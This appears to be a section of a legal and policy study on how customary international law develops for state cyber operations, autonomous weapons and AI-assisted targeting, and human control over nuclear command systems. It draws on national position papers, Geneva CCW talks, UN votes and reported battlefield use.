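The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by these norms, but following them is weak evidence of custom because states deliberately called them voluntary. The norm on critical infrastructure is also partly circular, since it is a norm against damaging infrastructure contrary to a state's legal obligations and does not define those obligations. Where a norm overlaps with existing law, as the one on human rights does, calling it voluntary does not weaken the existing duty.

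By 2025 more than thirty states had published national positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. The African Union adopted a common position in early 2024, and the European Union adopted one that November. Counting the members of both, about a hundred states had stated a position individually or collectively, a much broader group than the six European democracies whose spying laws the Tallinn experts cited.

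States now have a permanent place to compare these views. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, reports that the last working group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, after four years of work, and agreed on a "permanent mechanism". According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the states saw great value in exchanging national positions. The new body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the mechanism's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. The mechanism covers five subjects: international law, threats, norms, confidence-building and capacity development. States will review its work every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

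The UN Global Mechanism can collect opinions but cannot settle the law by itself. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information-security association, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session. Many Western governments think existing law is sufficient. Russia's request for a treaty suggests that it does not expect custom to supply the rules it wants, though the request does not prove that no customary rule exists.

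### The dispute over sovereignty

States agree that they are sovereign but disagree about whether a state breaks international law merely by entering or disrupting computers in another state without permission.

Some operations are unlawful whatever the answer. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and states broadly accept that a cyber operation can violate this prohibition if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Custom also prohibits intervention, meaning coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. Egan's example was an operation that manipulates another country's election results. The dispute concerns operations that neither use force nor intervene in this sense, such as disabling a company's servers for a day or entering a ministry's network without changing anything.

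In May 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental but was not persuaded that it yields a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The government's position was that there is "no such rule as a matter of current international law". Other governments have taken a range of positions:

| Government | When does an intrusion below the level of force or intervention violate sovereignty? |
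|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2018) | Never, because there is no separate rule for cyber operations |
| United States (2016) | Not automatically; the line was still under study |
| Israel (2020) | No settled position on how far the law protects a state's networks and data |
| Germany (2021) | When its effects in the other state are more than negligible |
| Canada (2022) | When its effects are serious enough; spying alone is not a breach |
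| France (2019) | Any unauthorised entry into French systems may be a breach |
| African Union (2024) | Any unauthorised access, even without harm |

The United States has become less willing to treat cyber intrusions as violations of sovereignty. The Defense Department said in a 1999 study that unauthorised entry into another country's computers "may very well end up being regarded as a violation" of sovereignty. Egan said in 2016 that remote operations were not unlawful in themselves, especially where they had little or no effect. In 2020 the department's general counsel, Paul Ney, went further and found too little consistent practice and opinio juris to support a general customary ban on such operations. By then the United States had built a large cyber force and had more to lose from a strict rule.

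In a statement held by the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel said it had "largely refrained thus far" from specifying whether and how particular rules apply. Israeli official Roy Schöndorf also questioned whether the traditional account of intervention, which focuses on military coercion, was adequate for cyberspace, according to a summary from the Hebrew University. Israel's silence is hard to read as acquiescence because the government has explained that it is undecided.

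The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. France and Germany apply an old rule protecting a state's territory to hacking. On their view, nobody has to show that states have refrained from hacking in the past, and a state that wants an exception must claim it openly, so secrecy favours the target. Britain treats sovereignty as a principle from which more specific rules have grown, each based on its own state practice. A ban on remote intrusion would then need its own general practice, which is very hard to find when states act in secret, so secrecy favours the intruder.

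International judges have applied sovereignty as a rule in its own right. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission, and it did not need to find that Britain had coerced Albania. But British ships and crews were physically present there, as aircraft were in the *Nicaragua* case, whereas a hacker can act from home. That difference matters less when an operation destroys equipment abroad than when it copies a file. Copying a file is more like intercepting foreign radio signals from a state's own soil, which is lawful in some cases.

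The case for a customary rule is strongest when a cyber operation causes physical damage or a serious loss of function in another state. Many governments from different regions say that such operations can violate sovereignty, and this conclusion follows fairly easily from older law. Canada and the African Union have taken opposite positions on whether intrusions with little or no effect violate sovereignty, and no general rule has formed for them.

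Britain might claim an exemption as a persistent objector, since it has objected publicly and repeated its view in 2022. But if the French reading is correct, the rule existed long before the internet and Britain objected too late. If the British reading is correct, Britain needs no exemption unless a rule develops.

### Agreement in general, disagreement about secrecy

The published positions agree mainly on broad propositions, namely that the UN Charter applies, that states must settle disputes peacefully, and that a state is responsible for operations by its own organs. They agree less on what a state must do about hackers on its territory. France and many other European governments recognise a legal duty to act against harmful operations they know of, while Britain, the United States and Israel doubt that customary law yet imposes one. Israel counts a wartime operation as an "attack"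 only if it is expected to physically damage tangible objects. Other states would also protect some civilian data.

One disagreement is over whether a state can respond to a covert cyber intrusion without giving notice. Before taking countermeasures against a breach of international law, a state must usually call on the offending state to comply and notify it of the planned response. In a public speech in 2018, Attorney General Jeremy Wright said Britain was not always legally bound to give this notice when responding to a covert intrusion, because doing so could expose sensitive capabilities.

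Governments also differ over evidence. The 2015 UN report recommended that states substantiate their accusations, but Egan and Wright both said that the law does not require a state to reveal the evidence behind an attribution. Withholding evidence protects intelligence sources but leaves third states with little basis for judging whether a countermeasure hit the right target, whatever they think of the legal claim.

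### What kind of evidence is a position paper?

The legal effect of a government's position paper on cyber operations depends on which rule the government is discussing. If it explains how the UN Charter's ban on force applies to hacking, it is interpreting a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice in applying a treaty carries particular weight if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Forty similar papers would help to show that agreement, even if they did not create a new customary rule.

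A position on sovereignty or intervention, by contrast, concerns customary law. The paper stating it can count as both *opinio juris* and state practice, but using it to prove both raises the same worry as the *Tadić* method, that law is being made from words alone.

The papers are therefore most useful as evidence when they apply a customary rule that already exists. They need only show how states understand the rule, and broad agreement among a hundred governments would be strong evidence of that. They are weaker evidence of a new duty, such as a duty to police hackers, unless public laws, protests or investigations support it. If a government announces a rule in its paper but never invokes it when somebody attacks its hospitals, other states have reason to doubt how seriously it takes the rule.

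Some papers are also deliberately tentative. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that respect for sovereignty is an obligation, but that its precise limits in cyberspace had not fully crystallised. A lawyer can count this as support for a rule but not for any particular threshold. Thirty such statements would add up to a large majority for a prohibition, but would not establish which cyber operations it prohibits.

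### When hidden conduct contradicts the paper

In January 2018 Dutch news media reported that the country's intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and watched its members through a security camera. The Dutch government issued its statement on sovereignty eighteen months later. It is unclear whether the reported operation contradicted that statement, because the government had left open whether quiet observation violates sovereignty. Vague statements are easy to reconcile with secret operations, which may be one reason governments write them.

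A state's position paper would still carry weight even if a secret cyber operation clearly contradicted it. Navarrete and Buchan argue that secret acts cannot qualify as state practice, and if the operation were exposed, the state could deny it and leave its stated view intact. The paper loses weight when such operations are routinely exposed and the state neither denies them nor defends them as lawful, because its public view then looks less and less like a belief that guides its conduct.

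Openly declared conduct has much more effect on custom. Egan acknowledged that American forces were carrying out cyber operations against the Islamic State. In 2018 the Defense Department announced a strategy of "defending forward", which meant disrupting malicious activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. That October the press reported an American operation against Russians who were trying to influence the US midterm elections. Ney publicly set out a legal position to go with the strategy in a 2020 speech. Other states still could not see most of the operations, but they knew that a major cyber power claimed considerable freedom to act inside foreign networks.

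That public claim makes a blanket ban on remote intrusion harder to establish, much as open reliance on deterrence hampered a ban on nuclear weapons. It does not prove that such intrusion is permitted, since the African Union and others reject the claim. Egan's argument has a similar limit. He argued that intelligence collection is too common for a blanket ban to exist, but warned that a particular operation might still violate some other rule.

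## Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

The most discussed candidate for a customary rule on AI is that humans must keep control over the use of force. Governments have debated it in Geneva for more than ten years, so there is a large public record of their positions, but outsiders know little about how armed forces use autonomous weapons.

"Human control" can mean only that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful. It can also mean that the people using a weapon must be able to foresee and limit its effects in each attack, or that a person must approve every target. Nearly all governments accept that a person must judge legality, and very few argue that the law already requires a person to approve every target. Most of the dispute is about how far people must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects after launch.

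### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any weapon. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians.

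In December 2025, the UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that IHL, human rights law and the UN Charter apply to autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks of the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, recorded provisional agreement that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Russia and Israel, which oppose a new treaty, also say that IHL applies fully to these weapons.

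This agreement already settles many questions. For example, an army that launches a drone that cannot tell an ambulance from a troop carrier cannot excuse the result by blaming the software, because the person who decided to launch it had to judge whether the attack would be lawful. This conclusion follows from long-established rules, so it holds even when states keep their practice secret.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It does not specify how long before the strike they may decide, or whether they must be able to call the weapon back.

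### Word order in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. This is a weaker requirement than human control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can call back.

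The December 2025 draft went further. It said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through measures such as limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack such control.

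At the group's last session, which ended in September 2026, delegates spent hours on whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, Israel feared that the original order would suggest ongoing human control over a weapon in operation, while Pakistan feared that "control" on its own would suggest that a machine could control itself.

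Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, to mean that someone must be able to act on a judgment at the moment the law requires it. Pakistan distinguished care from the ability to act. An officer may take great care before launching a weapon and still be unable to stop it when a school bus drives into the target area.

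The United Nations transcript and two others from September give a fairly clear picture of who treats human control as law:

| Speaker | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Existing IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself |
| Norway | Humans must make the judgments that the law requires and be able to act on them |
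| Pakistan | The measures of control should be mandatory |
| Denmark | IHL has no explicit rule on human control, but complying with it always takes some human involvement |
| Canada | Human judgment is fundamental, but the listed measures are not cumulative obligations |
| China | Human control should be a core element, but there can be no uniform standard of responsibility |
| Russia | Human control helps to ensure compliance, and each state should choose its form |
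| Israel | Human judgment and control are possible means of complying with IHL, not a standalone rule |
| Turkey | The text creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL |
| United States | Control and human judgment are necessary in upholding compliance with IHL |

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, the group's chair said the result included a requirement of control and human judgment (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Governments that build and use these weapons, including the United States, Russia, China and India, welcomed the report. The report is the best single piece of evidence that states accept some duty of human control.

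States reached consensus only after substantially weakening the report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the United States and Russia were among the states that weakened it, and the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil thought existing law already banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, and regretted that the report no longer recognised this ban.

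Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey said that accepting the text was not an acknowledgement of "settled rules of customary international law", according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey understood the word "must" in the report to restate whatever obligations each state already had. States seldom say so plainly what they do not accept as law. The statement limits what anyone can infer from Turkey's agreement, and may support a claim to be a persistent objector if Turkey keeps repeating it.

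### What the review conference decided

A large group of states hoped to open negotiations on a binding treaty at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, but they did not succeed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference told the expert group to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

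The opponents' reasons matter more for custom than the failure itself. By arguing that existing law is enough, Russia rejects a new duty but confirms the old ones, including for weapons it keeps secret. Many supporters want a treaty because they think the existing rules were not made for automated targeting. That view is hard to reconcile with a claim that custom already contains the rule they want.

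### Votes, summits and national directives

Support is broader in the UN General Assembly because no state has a veto there. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 156 states backed that year's draft resolution, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 163 in October 2026. The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 text, which asked the CCW's parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation". A state that votes for this expresses a wish to work towards a rule, so its vote is poor evidence that it thinks one already exists.

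The CCW talks do not cover AI decision-support systems, because a weapon counts as autonomous there only if it can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator's intervention. Software that proposes a target to an officer, who then orders an ordinary air strike, falls outside the definition. Other political processes have a wider scope. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly sixty states had endorsed by late 2024. The declaration is expressly non-binding and calls for legal reviews, trained personnel and use within a responsible human chain of command.

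A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support. About sixty states, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, Reuters reported. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves relative to adversaries. This explanation is political, and refusing to sign a non-binding text does not show what a government thinks the law is.

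National directives are stronger evidence, because officers have to follow them. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. Britain's 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

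Both formulas are public and count as state practice. But neither government presents its formula as a customary duty, and a defence department can rewrite a directive without breaking international law. The near-certainty standard that President Obama announced for drone strikes had the same weakness.

### What is known about use

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The evidence about them varies a great deal in quality:

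| System or conflict | What is known about the human role | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980 | It can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself | Official acknowledgement by the US Navy |
| Patriot air defence batteries, Iraq, 2003 | They operated largely automatically and shot down two allied aircraft | Official acknowledgement in American and British inquiries |
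| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1990s | It circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars without a further command | The manufacturer's publicity and journalism |
| Kargu-2 drones, Libya, 2020 | They were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator | A UN expert panel; the manufacturer disputed its account |
| The Gospel, Gaza, since 2023 | It proposes targets for analysts to examine | Official acknowledgement of the system; leaks to journalists for the details |
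| Lavender, Gaza, since 2023 | It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and some officers spent about 20 seconds on each | Leaks to journalists by six unnamed intelligence officers; Israel's military disputed the account |
| Drones in Ukraine | Some complete the final approach after losing contact with the pilot | Official acknowledgement and journalism |
| US air strikes in Iraq and Syria, February 2024 | Image-recognition software helped to narrow down targets, and people checked its results | Official acknowledgement to a journalist |
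| US operations against Iran, 2026 | AI tools sifted data, while humans made the final decisions on what to shoot | Official acknowledgement, in general terms |

(Loitering munitions are drones that wait over an area until they find something to attack, and destroy themselves in doing so.)

Reports from 2026 cover more conflicts but give little detail. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, mentions a growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Such reports often use "autonomous" loosely, for anything from a remotely piloted drone with navigation software to a weapon that picks its own target, so a lawyer could not use them to show that a particular state had let a machine choose a target.

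Governments give the most detail about the least controversial uses. Navies openly explain that some guns can shoot down missiles automatically. For attacks on people, governments mostly give a general assurance that humans decide, and almost everything known about how those people decide comes from leaks.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published officers' claims that reviews of Lavender's targets were so short that they were little more than a formality. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. If the officers were right, the practice contradicted the official account, but Israel did not defend a right to attack without a proper check. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, its reply tends to confirm that someone must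 verify a target. The reply does not show how thorough the law requires the check to be, and Israel denies that any particular procedure is obligatory.

### A strike does not show who decided

After a strike, outsiders can rarely tell how much a human decided. Even a record of an officer pressing "approve" would not be enough, because the officer may have accepted the computer's suggestion without really examining it, a tendency called automation bias.

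The measures of control in the December 2025 draft differ in how easily outsiders could check them:

| Measure | Could another state detect a breach? |
|---|---|
| Restrict the weapon to a defined area and time | Partly, from where and when it strikes |
| Restrict it to military objects | Partly, from what it hits |
| Build in a way to deactivate or destroy it | Sometimes, by examining a captured weapon |
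| Prevent it from changing its own mission parameters | Rarely, and only with access to the software |
| Have a human assess the legal obligations | Hardly ever, without internal records |

The ICRC asked the negotiators to go further and limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, which would exclude civilian buildings that soldiers are using. It argued that such objects are less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. The limit would also be among the easier ones to monitor, because a destroyed tank looks very different from a destroyed apartment block.

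Captured weapons can also provide evidence. Ukraine and Russia regularly take apart each other's drones. In September the chair of the Geneva talks explained that the agreed characterization depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. This helps outside observers, because a technician may be able to establish what a drone can do without knowing whether anyone used its autonomous mode. It doesn't help them assess decision-support systems, which stay on servers far behind the front.

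Israel wanted the text to focus on whether an attack complies with IHL, not on the decision-making that leads to it. That focus would not necessarily make monitoring easier. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected, and civilian deaths alone do not prove that the attacker expected them. An investigator would still need to know what the software displayed and what the officer believed.

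The loss of "traceability" from the September report is therefore more serious than it sounds. A traceable system keeps records that let investigators reconstruct who knew what and who made each decision. Few foreign governments would ever see these records, but a military prosecutor or inspector could.

### Norms that form in design and use

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that norms can emerge from the work of engineers, trainers and soldiers as well as from public debate. They think lawyers and diplomats have overlooked this source of norms, by which they mean shared understandings of what is appropriate.

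Air defence shows how the human role in targeting can shrink without any government proposing that as a rule. Engineers build a system that reacts faster than a person can think, and the army trains its crews to trust the software because doubting it could get them killed. The crews get used to supervising the system instead of choosing targets. Other countries buy the system and train their crews the same way. After thirty years, a human role that might once have seemed alarmingly small looks normal.

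Three allied airmen died in the Patriot incidents of 2003, in which crews had seconds to decide whether to overrule the missile batteries' software. An American task force found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts concluded that operators often have too little time and understanding to exercise real control.

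The September talks offer some support for this argument. Singapore rejected Ireland's wording because it would not work for air defence. An existing technology had limited what a diplomat considered feasible, and the proposed rule had to accommodate it. The argument is less convincing as a prediction for other weapons. Air defence systems mostly fire at missiles and aircraft near something they protect, so people may accept automation there and still reject it for a drone that hunts soldiers in a town.

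Bode does not claim that these norms are customary law. Custom requires opinio juris as well as practice, and an engineer who shortens an operator's decision time is not expressing a legal view on the state's behalf. Much of the work also takes place in laboratories and training centres that other governments cannot observe. These norms can still affect the law indirectly, because IHL often measures conduct against what a reasonable commander would have done. Trusting the software may start to look reasonable if every commander has learned to do it.

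### Why Deeks expects a path like cyber norms

Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" to describe official secrecy around software that is itself hard to explain. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), she expected regulation to develop more like the norms on cyber operations than like nuclear arms control.

AI targeting programs differ from nuclear weapons largely in what states can verify. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, and satellites can count missile silos. A targeting program can run on ordinary computers, and an army can copy or alter it in minutes. Many of its components come from companies that also sell to civilians. Two rivals could agree to limit such programs, but neither could easily confirm that the other had complied. States are therefore more likely to begin with unilateral statements, voluntary principles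 and agreements among allies.

Events since then mostly fit this prediction. The political declaration, the summits and the November compromise all resemble the cyber process more than a missile treaty. Deeks's comparison works less well for an autonomous weapon's hardware. States can examine wreckage and restrict where drones operate, so a binding rule on particular weapons, such as those that target people, is more realistic than a treaty on military software.

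If custom on AI develops as it has for cyber operations, governments will probably state with growing confidence how existing rules apply, but rarely accuse one another of breaking a specific rule. So far they have published much less about AI-assisted targeting than about cyber operations.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets out the legal duty that comes closest to regulating a weapon before anyone uses it. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For an autonomous weapon, reviewers would ask whether commanders could direct it at lawful targets and predict its effects well enough.

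Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not among them. It therefore matters in practice whether Article 36, which requires parties to review new weapons, also binds these states as custom, and lawyers disagree. The ICRC holds that every state must review new weapons because it cannot otherwise be sure that it is respecting the bans that bind it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts could not agree on whether the article reflects custom. Natalia Jevglevskaja's *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* (2018) found too little practice and opinio juris to show that it does.

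The practice is thin because at most a few dozen states are known to conduct weapons reviews. The United States has done so since 1974, before the protocol existed, so it may have acted from prudence rather than legal obligation. Turkey's September statement also suggests that reviews may not reflect a general legal duty, since it insisted that each state conducts the reviews mentioned in the report "in accordance with its own obligations".

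The sceptics have the better case on Article 36 itself. The ICRC explains why a careful state would examine its weapons, but does not show that customary law requires a formal procedure for doing so.

Governments rarely publish their legal reviews of new weapons, which describe what a weapon can do and where it fails. An unpublished review adds little to custom on human control. If lawyers in ten countries each concluded in secret that a drone must not attack people without an officer's approval, no government could know about or rely on their agreement. But when a state announces that it reviews every new weapon, other states can treat the announcement as practice supporting a duty to review, even if they never see a result.

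AI creates a further problem because software changes after the review. An update may alter which objects a drone recognises, and reviewers may not learn of it. The December 2025 draft called for reviews of modifications that significantly affect targeting. In September France listed reviews of modified systems among the points missing from the final report, and the United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review changes. The draft also encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations".

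### Is a duty of human control emerging?

Supporters of an emerging duty can point to public practice from every region. More than 150 states have backed the General Assembly's resolutions, and all the main military powers in the CCW joined a consensus on the need for control and human judgment. Directives in some of the most advanced armed forces require human involvement, and governments deny reporters' allegations that this involvement has become a formality. In the public record described here, no state claims a right to let machines use force without any human responsibility.

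The ICRC also argues, on more strictly legal grounds, that rules already binding on every state imply a duty to control a weapon's effects. Those rules require attackers to direct their weapons at lawful targets and limit the effects, which they can't do with a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee. The International Law Commission cautiously accepts some reasoning of this kind, and Denmark's position comes close to it without naming a separate rule.

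However, several states with a particular interest in the subject have openly rejected a new legal standard. Israel and Turkey did so in September, and Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. They agree on the word "control" but differ widely on what it requires. States have also used automated air defences for decades, which is evidence against any rule that a person must approve each target. Some of the rule's strongest supporters themselves say it has yet to be made. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned of "a moral red line" in a joint appeal for new prohibitions, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

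The ICRC's argument is persuasive as an account of existing law. People who plan or decide on an attack must judge its legality, and they cannot do so without a reasonable idea of what the weapon will do. Custom does not yet require them to keep a weapon under control throughout its operation or to approve every target. The main obstacle to these additional duties is public objection by states that would have to accept them, not secrecy. The nuclear powers' open reliance on deterrence similarly stopped a customary ban on nuclear weapons from forming.

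Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to working out what the existing duty requires. If the law requires a human judgment, someone has to establish how much information and time a reasonable judgment takes, and states could normally do this by comparing their practices. At present they have directives that call for "appropriate" judgment and leaked accounts of officers who made that judgment in 20 seconds. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges among states on how they implement IHL for autonomous weapons, and India wanted a similar discussion of national practice. Governments could describe how long reviewers have, what they must see and when they may refuse a target, without revealing how the software finds targets.

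## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

States mostly agree that a human should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, even those that disagree about how much control people must have over a drone. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported this principle in some form. The systems that would carry out the decision are among their most closely guarded secrets, so other governments have little evidence beyond these statements.

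### What the nuclear-armed states have said

Most of the statements below appear in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Date and setting | Wording | Legal character |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022, defence AI strategy | It will maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | National policy |
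| United States, United Kingdom and France | August 2022, paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference | They will "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint political commitment |
| United States and China | 16 November 2024, leaders' meeting in Lima | They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint political statement |
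| United States | Defence statute for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Domestic law declaring a policy |
| China | November 2025, arms control white paper | It is essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | National policy |
| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | National policy |
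| United States | May 2026, report for the NPT review conference | It will keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | National policy |
| Russia | 2026, report for the same conference | Human "involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Description of its own practice |
| Pakistan | Response to a December 2024 UN resolution | Human control over nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" | Political support |

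The list has no statement from Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a pledge about how it would decide to use them would come close to an admission. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the weapons, but provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers under standing orders would launch that strike.

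At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### The launch decision and the systems around it

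A president who orders a nuclear strike depends on many people and machines. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, analysts judge whether an alarm is real, and planners prepare a list of possible responses. A communications network then carries the president's order to the crews. Together, these make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

AI can enter this chain at many points without making the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) records that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in planning and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

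How much of this the pledges cover depends on their wording. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the Lima statement as an echo of the 2022 paper, but it is a good deal narrower:

| Use of AI | Lima statement, 2024 | US, British and French paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a missile attack, and nobody checks the data | Not covered | Breach, if the report is critical to informing the decision |
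| Software ranks the possible responses, and officers review them | Not covered | Allowed, if the officers are really involved |
| Software decides to launch | Breach | Breach |
| Software alone turns the president's decision into orders to the crews | Probably not covered | Breach, if this step is critical to executing the decision |

The first row may matter most. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. He had no authority to launch anything. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that humans in the loop have historically verified warning data and dealt with technical faults, as well as making launch decisions. If software replaced the duty officer, a president could still make the final decision, but could be responding to an attack that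 was not happening.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Association, identifies two more dangers in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Faster warfare leaves less time for judgment, and stress makes leaders more vulnerable to automation bias. A leader could therefore formally make the decision but have very little real choice. Kimball also notes that states have not agreed on definitions of the principle and have no way to hold one another to account for it.

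### Why supporters of the principle voted against it

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on the subject, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed the resolution, titled *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

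None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS. At least six of the nine had already endorsed some version of the principle or did so within months.

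Russia gave the fullest reasons before the committee vote in October. According to an automatic transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), it wanted the nuclear-armed states to lead discussion of such "extremely sensitive issues" as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also called the text premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. In giving these reasons, Russia did not claim that a machine may launch nuclear weapons. Its objection to undefined terms is fair, although its own NPT report used equally vague wording a few months later.

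The western powers' votes are harder to interpret. Their 2022 commitment covers "critical" actions, whereas the resolution covers command systems as a whole, including communications. They may have objected to that breadth, or to the request to publish policies and tell other states how they implement them. They may also have preferred to address the issue through the NPT. They made their 2022 commitment at an NPT conference, and in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the year's nuclear resolutions, France, Britain and the United States called the treaty the foundation for nuclear disarmament.

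American opposition to international rules on AI probably played a part too. The United States objected that a separate resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The UN reported that this resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed. Its much larger majority suggests that many governments were willing to discuss military AI but hesitated over its nuclear uses.

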